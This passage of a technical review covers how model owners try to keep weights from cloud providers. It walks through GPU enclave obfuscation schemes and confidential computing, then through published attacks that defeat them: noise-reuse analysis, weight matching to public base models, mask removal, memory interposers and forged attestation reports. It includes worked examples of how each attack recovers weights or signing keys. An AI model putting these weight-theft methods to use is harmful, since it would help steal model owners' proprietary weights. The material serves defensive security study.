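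A shortcut reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. The enclave stores ten lists of noise and the layer's output for each list, then combines them in new random proportions for every query. The stored lists take up about 0.7 MB per layer, compared with 224 MB for the weights the enclave would otherwise load.

The noise then looks random, but for Llama 3 8B, every list of 14,336 noise values is a mixture of the same ten lists. Saini and colleagues used this pattern to break a protocol modelled on TransLinkGuard. The attacker first has the enclave blind zeros, so it returns only noise. Slightly more than ten samples are enough to work out every mixture the enclave could produce. The attacker then sends a list containing a single 1 and filters out the noise to see where the 1 has moved.

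Suppose that the enclave stores just one list of noise, which becomes (2, 1, 3) after reordering:

- Attacker's input: (1, 0, 0)
- Enclave's output: (10, 6, 15)
- After subtracting 5 × (2, 1, 3): **(0, 1, 0)**

No other multiple of the noise leaves a single 1, so the enclave must have moved the first number to second place. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order, and therefore the real weights.

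Recovering one layer's order took about 6 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave.

Storing more lists or using a random selection of them only delayed the attack. Fresh noise would stop it, but made the model 37 to 55 times slower than it was with the shortcut. The researchers tested simulations, and they assumed that anyone running TransLinkGuard on a large language model would need the shortcut. The attacker also has to replace the data that the GPU sends to the enclave, and an enclave that checked the GPU's work might notice.

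SOTER and TSQP have such checks, but the checks have the same flaw. Both systems hide test inputs among the real ones and compare the GPU's answers with answers the enclave can calculate with little work. In SOTER, every test input is a mixture of ten stored inputs. Saini and colleagues could work out what the tests had in common by comparing two batches of traffic, each from slightly more than ten queries. In their simulation, an attacker could then answer the tests correctly and tamper with all the other answers.

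### Matching the weights to a public model

Fresh noise protects the data but not the disguised weights, which stay on the GPU. Scaling changes the size of a neuron's weights but leaves their proportions alone. A standard way to compare proportions is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have exactly the same proportions and close to 0 when they are unrelated:

- cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

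Suppose that the owner fine-tuned a public base model in which the two neurons had weights (3.1, −0.9) and (0.9, 2.1). The provider compares the disguised weights (5, 10) with both:

- With (0.9, 2.1): 25.5 ÷ 25.54 = **0.998**
- With (3.1, −0.9): 6.5 ÷ 36.09 = 0.18

The disguised weights clearly belong to the second neuron. They are 4.89 times as long as the public ones, so the provider can estimate the scaling factor as 4.89, close to the true value of 5. Dividing the disguised weights by 4.89 gives (1.02, 2.04), which is much closer to the owner's private weights, (1, 2), than the public weights are. The provider has therefore recovered most of what fine-tuning changed.

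Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, turned this idea into an attack called ArrowMatch. The attacker matches every disguised neuron to a public one, then uses some of the protected model's answers to adjust the lengths. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang's team showed five widely used schemes left the weights' directions unchanged and so were open to this attack. Zhou and colleagues later built the same matching step into a broader attack. Their copies of models protected by TransLinkGuard were 90.6% accurate on average, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the real weights.

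### Mixing, decoys and learned layers

GroupCover prevents simple matching by mixing the weights of several neurons. For example, the enclave could give the GPU the sum of the two neurons, and the first neuron plus twice the second:

- Weights on the GPU: (4, 1) and (5, 3)
- GPU's answers for the input (1, 1): 5 and 8
- Second neuron's output: 8 − 5 = 3
- First neuron's output: 5 − 3 = **2**

The mixed weights (4, 1) have a similarity of 0.86 to one public neuron and 0.61 to the other, so neither is a clear match. However, GroupCover chooses which neurons to mix by how similar their weights are, so Zhou and colleagues warn that the public model may help an attacker guess the groups. An attacker who knew the groups could probably estimate the mixing numbers, since mixing two neurons takes only four numbers and each neuron in a language model has thousands of weights to compare. Zhou and colleagues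 didn't test an attack on GroupCover.

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, criticise GroupCover for its high overhead and propose splitting each filter instead. The GPU receives a damaged version of every filter, B, some shared filters, P, and some decoys, all in a secret order. The enclave keeps the numbers α that put the real filter, W, back together:

- W = B + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …

If one shared filter is (4, 2) and its α is 0.5, the filter (3, −1) becomes (3, −1) − (2, 1) = (1, −2). For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns −1 for the damaged filter and 6 for the shared one, and the enclave calculates −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.

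Zheng and colleagues report that their defence reduced a thief's accuracy to random guessing, even when the thief had 10% of the training data. They also claim 16% less overhead than comparable schemes, but the abstract still has a drafting note beside that number to add the concrete value.

The efficient version of MirageNet has a weakness that the reported attacks don't seem to have used. It subtracts the same combination of shared filters from every filter in a layer, so comparing two damaged filters cancels the disguise:

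- Damaged filters: (3, −1) − (2, 1) = (1, −2), and (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1)
- Difference between the damaged filters: (2, −3)
- Difference between the real filters: **(2, −3)**

An attacker could look for the same differences in the public base model, but would still have to undo the shuffling of the filters and their input channels, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

Phantom (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) adds small obfuscation layers to a model and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose them. Bai and colleagues report that unauthorised users got about 10% accuracy on a task with ten categories and 1% on a task with 100. That is weak evidence of security, because the disguised models in Zhou and colleagues' tests also did no better than guessing until someone attacked them. The model-stealing attacks that Bai and colleagues tried had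 an average success rate of 6.99%, which is more useful evidence, although a new attack might do better. On an Intel enclave with an NVIDIA GPU, Phantom had 35% less delay than the most recent earlier scheme.

### Hiding the weights' direction

Designers can also prevent matching by adding a *mask* to each neuron's weights. The mask changes the weights' proportions, and the enclave later subtracts the mask's effect. Designers use *low-rank* masks so that this subtraction takes little computation. In a low-rank scheme, every neuron's mask is a combination of the same few lists of numbers, called directions.

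*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses such a mask for language models. It replaces the weights W with W + AB, where A and B are narrow grids of numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with two directions, calculating the mask's effect takes about 16,000 multiplications per token instead of 16.8 million. Xiong and colleagues report that LoRO made models 1.49 times slower on average, while running everything in the enclave made them 112 times slower. Stolen copies were 0.94 times as accurate as their baseline, while earlier schemes allowed copies at least 3.37 times as accurate.

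ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues proposed as a defence against their own ArrowMatch attack, combines a mask with scaling and reordering. In the original version, all the neurons in a layer share one secret direction, v. The enclave multiplies each neuron's weights, w, by a number p and adds a different multiple, q, of the mask:

- Disguised weights: p × w + q × v

Suppose that the two neurons have a third weight, making them (3, −1, 4) and (1, 2, 1). The public versions are (3.1, −0.9, 4.1) and (0.9, 2.1, 0.9), and v is (0, 0, 1). With p = 5 and q = 95, the second neuron becomes:

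- Disguised weights: 5 × (1, 2, 1) + 95 × (0, 0, 1) = (5, 10, 100)
- Similarity to its own public version: 0.47
- Similarity to the other neuron's public version: **0.79**

Matching now picks the wrong neuron, but the enclave can still recover the right answer. For the input (1, 1, 1), the GPU returns 115. The enclave subtracts 95 and divides by 5, which gives 4, the same as 1 + 2 + 1.

According to Liu and colleagues, ArrowCloak made ArrowMatch almost no better than black-box extraction. Wang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak had 2.83 times less overhead than keeping the whole model in an Intel enclave.

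### Removing ArrowCloak's mask

The mask in the example changes only the third number. Anyone who notices this can ignore that number and compare the first two, which are still 5 and 10. The similarities then go back to 0.998 for the right neuron and 0.18 for the wrong one.

A real mask affects all the numbers at once, but it can still stand out because every neuron in the layer shares its direction. Liu and colleagues find this direction with *singular value decomposition*, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of data varies most. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, then works as follows:

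1. It removes that direction from both the disguised weights and the public ones.
2. It pairs each disguised neuron with a different public neuron, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity.
3. It estimates each neuron's scaling factor and the amount of mask added to it, then reverses both.

The last step starts from the disguised weights, not the public ones, so it keeps the changes made by the owner's fine-tuning. The attacker needs only the disguised weights and the public base model, not training data or queries to the protected model.

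Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six models, including text and image classifiers, a model that outlines growths in medical images, and two versions of an image generator. The attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the neurons. The three rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'. The rebuilt image generators drew pictures similar to the originals', but details such as backgrounds and accessories differed. The full attack on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, took less than 12 seconds.

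They also derived a limit on how wrong the estimated direction can be. If θ is the angle between the true and estimated directions, λ measures the strength of the mask and δ measures the strength of everything else in the disguised weights, then:

- sin²θ ≤ 2δ ÷ λ

In the three classifiers, δ was less than 0.06% of λ in every protected layer, and the estimated direction was never off by more than 0.032 degrees. Under the conditions of the proof, the limit gets tighter as layers get wider. Large language models have wider layers than any tested here, so their size probably won't protect them.

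Wang and colleagues had argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as *learning with errors*, the problem of solving equations whose answers contain small random errors, which cryptographers believe is very hard. To rely on that hardness, a designer has to prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the equations. Liu and colleagues found that the argument went in the wrong direction, because it only rewrote ArrowCloak's formula in a form similar to those equations. The numbers in the formula also weren't random in the way the hard problem requires. Even when they built a model whose fine-tuning changes had the right kind of randomness, the attack matched 99.9% of its neurons.

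An owner could make the mask stronger by using more directions. The table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, in a task with two possible answers. The last column compares the arithmetic needed to correct the results with the arithmetic needed to run all the protected layers inside the enclave:

| Directions in the mask | Neurons matched | Agreement with the original | Enclave's work |
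|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the stolen copy was no better than guessing, but the enclave had to do about as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. The attacker could still match nearly every neuron, but the copy failed because the mask covered too much of the weights for the attacker to restore them.

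### Why combining disguises doesn't help

An owner might hope that several weak disguises would be strong together. Zhou and colleagues examined this for four operations: reordering, scaling, low-rank masks and *sparse* masks, which change only a few weights, as NNSplitter does. They proved that any practical combination of the four has the same form:

- Disguised weights = (W + S + L) × D × Π

W is the layer's grid of weights, with one neuron in each column. S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the neurons and Π reorders them. The proof simplifies the combination step by step. Two scalings combine into one, as do two reorderings. Adding two masks of the same kind gives another mask of that kind, as long as the total number of changed weights or directions stays small. Repeating the operations therefore never produces a new kind of disguise.

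Zhou and colleagues call this form the "security boundary" of the four operations, because every scheme built from them is a special case of it. The proof doesn't establish whether the form is secure, so they tested it with an attack called Collapse, which uses the public base model and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. If the masks change, the attack also needs at least four differently disguised versions of the same weights.

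Many schemes provide these versions themselves by changing their disguise every few rounds, which is meant to stop attackers from collecting information about a fixed one. But two disguises of the same weights can reveal more than one. Suppose that the neuron (1, 2, 1) first has a mask on its third weight and later on its first:

- First disguise: (5, 10, 100), where the first two weights have the ratio 1 : 2
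- Second disguise: (51, 2, 1), where the last two weights have the ratio 2 : 1
- Together: **1 : 2 : 1**

Collapse first works out which neurons in the different versions belong together, then finds and removes the low-rank masks. Next, it uses the public model to restore the neurons' order, estimate their scale and identify weights that a sparse mask has changed. It fills in those weights from the public model and fine-tunes the result on the labelled examples.

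The researchers tested four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights, on ten combinations of model and task. Someone with the real weights got 91.1% accuracy on average. An attacker with only the public model and the labelled examples got 62.5%. The table gives the average accuracy with the disguised weights alone and after Collapse:

| Scheme | Disguised weights alone | After Collapse |
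|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four operations | 39.7% | 90.0% |

All the schemes failed by about the same amount. The researchers ran each test only once, but the gap of almost 30 percentage points from the black-box result is far too large and consistent to be due to chance. They reproduced only how each scheme changes the weights, so the tests don't cover other protections, such as TransLinkGuard's noise. GroupCover's dense mixing falls outside the four operations, and the tests also left out ShadowNet, MirageNet and Phantom.

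Zhou and colleagues then added mixing to the four operations, so that every disguised neuron combines two real ones and the enclave also mixes the layer's inputs. The accuracy of copies made with Collapse fell to 62.2% on average, about the same as a black-box attacker achieves without the disguised weights. But for one small language model judging whether film reviews were positive, the copy was 66.9% accurate, compared with 51.2% for the black-box attacker.

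The result is promising, but Collapse wasn't designed to undo mixing, and ArrowCloak also looked safe until someone designed an attack for it. Zhou and colleagues don't claim the extended scheme is secure, and they leave attacks designed for it to future work.

The extra mixing added little to the running time, which was already long. In a prototype, one block of BERT-base (an attention step and the layers that follow it) took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's arithmetic took only about 5. Most of the rest went to correcting the results and moving data between the enclave and the GPU. The prototype's enclave code was in Python, so a finished product would probably be faster. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same dilemma in *SLIM*, a newer scheme for language models: secure schemes use the enclave so often that they are slow, and the fast ones aren't secure.

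### Models trained from scratch

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all need the public base model that the target was fine-tuned from. Liu and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model, using an independently trained model with the same architecture instead. ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09% of the neurons, and the copy was 51.8% accurate on a task with two possible answers. With the right base model, ArrowRevelio matched every neuron and the copy was 91.1% accurate.

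ArrowCloak doesn't hide which public model the owner started from. When Liu and colleagues removed the mask and scored how clearly the neurons matched each candidate, the right model scored 0.805 and the wrong one 0.009. A provider could run the same test on every public model with layers of the right size.

A model trained from scratch has no public version to match, which makes these attacks harder, but parts of them would still work. Singular value decomposition uses only the disguised weights, so it could still find ArrowCloak's mask. Collapse's first two stages don't use the public model either. If they worked equally well on a model trained from scratch, the attacker would have most of the layer's information and would mainly lack the neurons' order and scale.

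The provider can also find the order and scale without a public model. If the enclave sends the GPU real data, the provider can compare one layer's answers with the next layer's inputs, as in the example near the start of this section. If the enclave reuses its noise, the attack by Saini and colleagues can recover the order. Nobody appears to have tested a complete attack on a masked model trained from scratch. On present evidence, the owner of such a model would need fresh noise for every query as well as disguised weights, and fresh noise made Llama 3 8B take three minutes to begin its answer.

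## How well does confidential computing keep the provider out?

An owner who rents suitable server hardware can run the whole model inside hardware isolation, including its work on the GPU, and so doesn't have to disguise the weights or split the model. The performance loss is also fairly small. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the protection reduced throughput by 4% to 8% on an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

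Confidential computing works well against a provider that attacks only through software, but it is much weaker against one that opens the server. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to forge the signed reports that model owners rely on.

### From an empty server to a running model

NVIDIA has published only outlines of how its GPU protection works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents and open-source code. A protected deployment goes roughly like this:

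1. The provider's hypervisor starts a *confidential virtual machine* on a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts everything this virtual machine keeps in its private part of main memory, with a temporary key that the hypervisor can't read.
2. The GPU starts up, checking NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region that takes up most of its memory.
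3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 separate keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
4. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine compares the report with NVIDIA's list of approved values and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the owner's key server checks it. If everything matches, the server releases the key to the weights.
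6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory and encrypts them again with one of the keys it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in a *staging buffer*, a piece of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data over PCIe and decrypts it in its protected region.

The owner needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU. In PAL\*M, the attestation system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and adds it to the data the processor signs, so the owner receives one signed package covering the processor, the software and the GPU.

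The Hermes attack recovered whole models by recording traffic on the PCIe link, but with confidential computing such a recording captures the weights only in encrypted form. Copying GPU memory through the driver, as described earlier, should also fail, because the driver runs inside the virtual machine and the GPU blocks requests from outside it.

### How well the software barrier holds

Gu and colleagues tested the protection from the provider's side by trying to read all of the GPU's control registers from the host, about 4.2 million reads in total. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 1,042 returned another value. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of these registers do, so Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why the host can still read them.

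They also found several weaknesses in the traffic between the two chips. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the labels around them readable, so a provider can follow which commands are active. The provider could also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some commands by changing the pointers that mark the next one. The time a transfer takes partly reveals its size. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is unprotected, so the provider could tamper with that signal.

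None of these leaks exposed any weights. But Gu and colleagues couldn't directly examine the path the weights take, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the main parts of CUDA are closed source. They could see which keys CUDA requested, and inferred that it encrypts the weights as described above. That inference is probably right, but it relies on NVIDIA's design and indirect observation.

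The processor's protections have a longer record of flaws. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, CacheWarp in 2023 was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and two attacks on TDX followed in 2024. In February 2025, Google reported a weakness in AMD processors that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions. Gu and colleagues cite a 2026 attack, TELESCOPE, which leaks encrypted data from TDX through the performance counters of a neighbouring processor core.

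These attacks also matter for GPUs, because the virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU does and fully controls the GPU's settings. The chip makers can fix many such flaws with updates, so an owner's key server should refuse any machine whose report shows old firmware, even if the report's signature is genuine.

The software inside the virtual machine is another weak point. SGX can enclose a single program with a small supporting library, while TDX encloses a complete operating system and everything that runs on it. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use for this reason, but the owner has to trust far more code. Attestation can confirm that the owner's image is the one running, but it doesn't show that the image is secure. An image containing a remote-login tool with a weak password would still pass.

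### Why the weights are readable inside the GPU

The GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them. The H100 stores the decrypted weights in HBM and controls who may read them. A GPU could instead keep the weights encrypted in HBM and decrypt each one on its way to the arithmetic units, much as a CPU does with main memory.

Jain and colleagues explain this choice by speed. The GPU reads the weights again on every pass through the network, and decrypting them each time would, in their view, slow it down too much. Take a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, on a GPU that makes 100 passes a second:

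- Weights read per pass: 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB
- Decryption needed: 14 × 100 = **1,400 GB per second**

The PCIe link in their own server carried at most 32 GB per second, so encrypting that link is a far smaller job.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100, encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Blackwell's B100 chip does, but they couldn't test it because no cloud company then offered one with confidential computing switched on. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that both generations only control access to HBM and don't encrypt it. Neither team examined the contents of a Blackwell GPU's memory, so a cautious model owner should assume that weights stored there are readable.

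NVIDIA's newest generation is Vera Rubin. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* describes it as designed with confidential computing throughout, and *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* presents encryption across a whole rack as its main advance. This encryption protects data moving between chips, but not necessarily data held in a chip's memory. A model owner worried about physical attacks should ask NVIDIA whether the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is encrypted too.

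Reading HBM directly would be hard because it sits inside the same sealed package as the GPU. Main memory comes in modules that plug into slots, so someone can fit a device between the module and the slot. To read HBM, an attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine connections while the chip was running, and Gu and colleagues expect that this would often destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. But a provider could afford some failures. An H100 costs about $30,000, so ruining 30 of them would cost $900,000, which is less than many owners spend on training.

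### Models that need more than one GPU

The H100s that Chrapek and colleagues rented have 94 GB of memory each. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 GB at two bytes per weight, so it would need at least 22 of these GPUs. They would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and each link between them gives the provider another place to eavesdrop.

NVIDIA GPUs within a server exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. The first version of the protection allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode allows several H100s, but Gu and colleagues report that it encrypts only the PCIe traffic and leaves NVLink unencrypted to preserve speed. Chrapek and colleagues agree, and both teams expected Blackwell to add the encryption. Jain and colleagues instead describe NVLink as encrypted on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell, but their account of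 the H100 is less specific than the other two.

A provider that recorded traffic on an unencrypted NVLink would mostly see intermediate results, since each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights. But the attacks on partial enclaves showed that a layer's inputs and outputs can be enough to calculate its weights or train a replacement, and the link could expose similar data.

The alternative is to give each GPU its own virtual machine and send everything through the processors. That is secure but slow:

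- Ordinary GPU servers: 40 GB per second
- Confidential GPU servers: 3 GB per second
- Difference: **about 13 times slower**

Chrapek and colleagues take these speeds from earlier work. They add that encrypting the network traffic between machines can add up to 90% overhead. Every machine and chip that handles the unencrypted weights also has to support the protection. Jain and colleagues point out that one server without an enclave, or one accelerator of another type, breaks that protection.

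### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 language models on Intel processors and an H100. The table shows how much the protection slowed them down:

| Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| H100 GPU | 4.4–7.5% |
| One processor, SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| One processor, TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two processors, TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| Two processors, SGX | up to 230% |

The GPU result compares the version with 7 billion weights against the same version on the same GPU in an ordinary virtual machine. The single-processor results compare the protected model with one running directly on the machine, so part of TDX's slowdown comes from the virtual machine itself, which added an overhead of 1.8% to 5.4% before any security was switched on. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights had similar slowdowns on the processors, from 3.1% to 13.1%.

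On the GPU, the delay comes mainly from encrypting data for the PCIe link and from the extra time needed to start each small program, or kernel. Reading the weights from HBM takes no extra time because they are already decrypted. Much of the delay is therefore fixed, so it slows the GPU by a smaller percentage when the GPU does more work at a time. If protection adds 1 millisecond to a 12-millisecond step, the step takes 8% longer. If the GPU handles more users at once and the step takes 25 milliseconds, the same delay adds 4%.

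On a processor, the slowdown comes mostly from encrypting and decrypting main memory. It is greater with two processors because they also encrypt the traffic between them. The security software also ignores instructions about which processor's memory to use, so data often ends up in the wrong processor's memory. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 needed both processors, and it no longer produced a token within 200 milliseconds, which is roughly reading speed.

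If an owner spends $10 million a year on H100s, a 4% to 8% loss of throughput would add about $420,000 to $870,000 to the cost of serving the same customers. Few of the software disguises described earlier offer as much protection at such a low cost. But the 4% to 8% figure comes from a small model on one GPU. Jain and colleagues cite delays of 10% to 20%, and a model spread over many H100s could slow down much more because of the slow links.

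For small models with few simultaneous users, a CPU with confidential computing can be cheaper than a confidential H100 GPU. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that the H100 cost up to twice as much per token in such cases, but the CPU lost this advantage when it handled 128 requests together. They also considered CPUs more secure because CPUs encrypt their memory and the H100 doesn't. A month later, another team published an attack that exploited how this encryption works.

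### Listening to main memory

An *interposer* is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, so everything the processor writes to that module passes through it. The data is encrypted, but three attacks published in 2025 exploited it anyway.

Battering RAM uses an interposer to interfere with memory traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

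WireTap is a passive attack that reads data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its interposer, built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, extracted the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends this to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and to TDX. It describes building the equipment for less than $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas an earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the operating system's kernel, which a provider can do on its own servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes.

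WireTap and TEE.fail work because the processor's encryption is *deterministic*: writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes. A listener can't decrypt them but can recognise them when they come back. Suppose that a program signs a message by taking its secret key two bits at a time, and for each pair copies one of four known values to the same place in memory. The attacker has learned what each value looks like when encrypted:

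- 00 appears as K, 01 as R, 10 as M and 11 as T
- Encrypted bytes seen during signing: M, K, T
- Secret key: **10 00 11**

If the processor mixed fresh randomness into every write, the three copies would look like unrelated noise. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only up to 512 MB of memory. Intel changed the method to protect up to 1 TB on servers.

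This attack is poorly suited to reading weights directly. Each 16-byte block of encrypted data holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations for an attacker to recognise. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. However, the attack is well suited to stealing keys, and an attacker with the right key can get the weights.

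### What a forged report does to GPU protection

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign reports for any machine, including one with no protection.

A provider could use such a key even against an owner who deploys the model correctly. It would start an ordinary virtual machine and send the owner a signed report describing a confidential one. The owner's key server would verify the signature, hashes and firmware version, then release the decryption key for the weights. The provider could then decrypt and keep the weights without touching the GPU.

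The GPU's own report doesn't prevent this. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU that the workload wasn't using, in a different computer. They did this with two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, and both then ran without any hardware protection.

In a design like PAL\*M's, the virtual machine collects the GPU's report, and the processor signs a report on the virtual machine. Once the provider can forge the processor's signature, nothing trustworthy connects the GPU to the rest of the system, and the GPU that NVIDIA's technology is protecting may be in a different server.

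A provider could extract the key from a spare server without opening the one the owner rents, because a stolen key can sign reports for other machines. An inspector sent by the owner would therefore find nothing unusual about the rented server.

AMD's processors are affected too, though Chuang and colleagues demonstrated less against them. They extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, to stop software from using the same method to recognise data by its encrypted form. An interposer bypasses this feature by reading the memory traffic directly.

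### Patterns in encrypted memory and radio waves

According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, the HyperTheft attack extracted model weights in 2024 through *ciphertext side channels*, using patterns in encrypted memory. These patterns arise because a program's calculations depend on the weights, and deterministic encryption shows when a value in memory changes or repeats.

This risk mainly affects models that run on a CPU, because their changing values are held in main memory. A confidential GPU keeps most of these values in its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where the provider's software can't see even an encrypted version of them. The risk therefore matters more to an owner who runs a small model on a CPU to save money.

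Encryption doesn't protect against measurements of the arithmetic, because the chip has to calculate with unencrypted numbers. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improves on BarraCUDA, the attack that took five to six minutes to recover each weight from electromagnetic emissions. The researchers placed a probe over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for edge devices, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network.

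The main idea of *Kraken* is to model the GPU more realistically. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and many of these threads use the same weight at the same moment with different inputs. Adding up their expected power use gives a much clearer signal than modelling one thread. The network also uses each weight again at other times, so *Kraken* combines those moments as well. It needed a few hundred thousand recordings at most, and about 10,000 in one favourable case, compared with millions for BarraCUDA.

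They also aimed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, while it ran a language model with about 1 billion weights. From a metre away and through glass, they could detect signals that depended on the weights. They tried to identify one weight in each of three grids, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. After 2 million recordings, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates.

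Horvath and colleagues say the long-distance attack isn't practical yet. Without the seven known weights, an attacker would have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ (about 17.6 trillion) combinations for every weight. The attacker would also need to hold some of the inputs fixed, which is difficult with a language model. An attacker who already has the public base model needs only the owner's LoRA correction, but that can contain about 524,000 numbers for a single layer.

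They didn't test a GPU in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues describe nothing in NVIDIA's design that would remove these emissions, so confidential mode probably doesn't reduce them much. Metal shielding would block the antenna, but it wouldn't stop a provider that can open the case and place a probe on the chip. For now, a provider can get the weights much more easily with an interposer.

### "Out of scope"

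Intel said the TEE.fail research didn't change its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Intel has also told Chuang's team that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

The position makes sense for the customers the chip makers seem to have had in mind. A bank that rents servers may trust the cloud company to guard the building but worry about a curious administrator or a hacker who takes over the hypervisor. Confidential computing protects well against both. Chuang and colleagues note that server enclaves were designed for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security.

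Chuang and colleagues summarise the chip makers' position: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." This assumption excludes the very threat that concerns an owner who wants protection from the provider. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and can take a server out of service whenever it likes. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM, and says the attack leaves no trace.

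The protection is still worth having against such a provider because it makes theft harder. One administrator could otherwise copy the weights from a desk in under a minute, whereas a thief now has to obtain hardware, open a server, modify its kernel and build a convincing fake deployment. A company could do this cheaply, but a lone employee would struggle to do it unnoticed, especially if different people handle hardware and software. It would also be hard to pass off a soldered interposer and a forged report as routine maintenance.

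Some operators of enclave-based services responded to TEE.fail by checking where a machine is. Their software accepts an attestation report only if there is evidence that the hardware is in a recognised cloud data centre. This helps blockchain networks, where anyone can join with a server at home, but it doesn't protect a model owner from a cloud provider that runs the data centre.

A list of approved processors would be more useful. The key server would release the weights only to particular chips, so a key stolen from a spare server would no longer work. The provider could still attack a listed machine, so the owner would need to have each one inspected before listing it, then keep it in a locked cage with seals or cameras that the provider doesn't control. The owner would then be relying on physical security as much as on cryptography.

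### Products in 2026

NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies and other businesses, while protecting both the model and the data using hardware isolation and cryptographic attestation. A customer who rents a *bare-metal* server gets the whole machine and normally runs its own operating system on it, without the provider's hypervisor.

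The new design should make software attacks harder, since the hypervisor is the provider's most convenient tool. It also suits large models, which usually fill whole servers. But the provider still has physical access to the machine. Unless the design also protects against interposers, the objections to the "out of scope" reply still apply.

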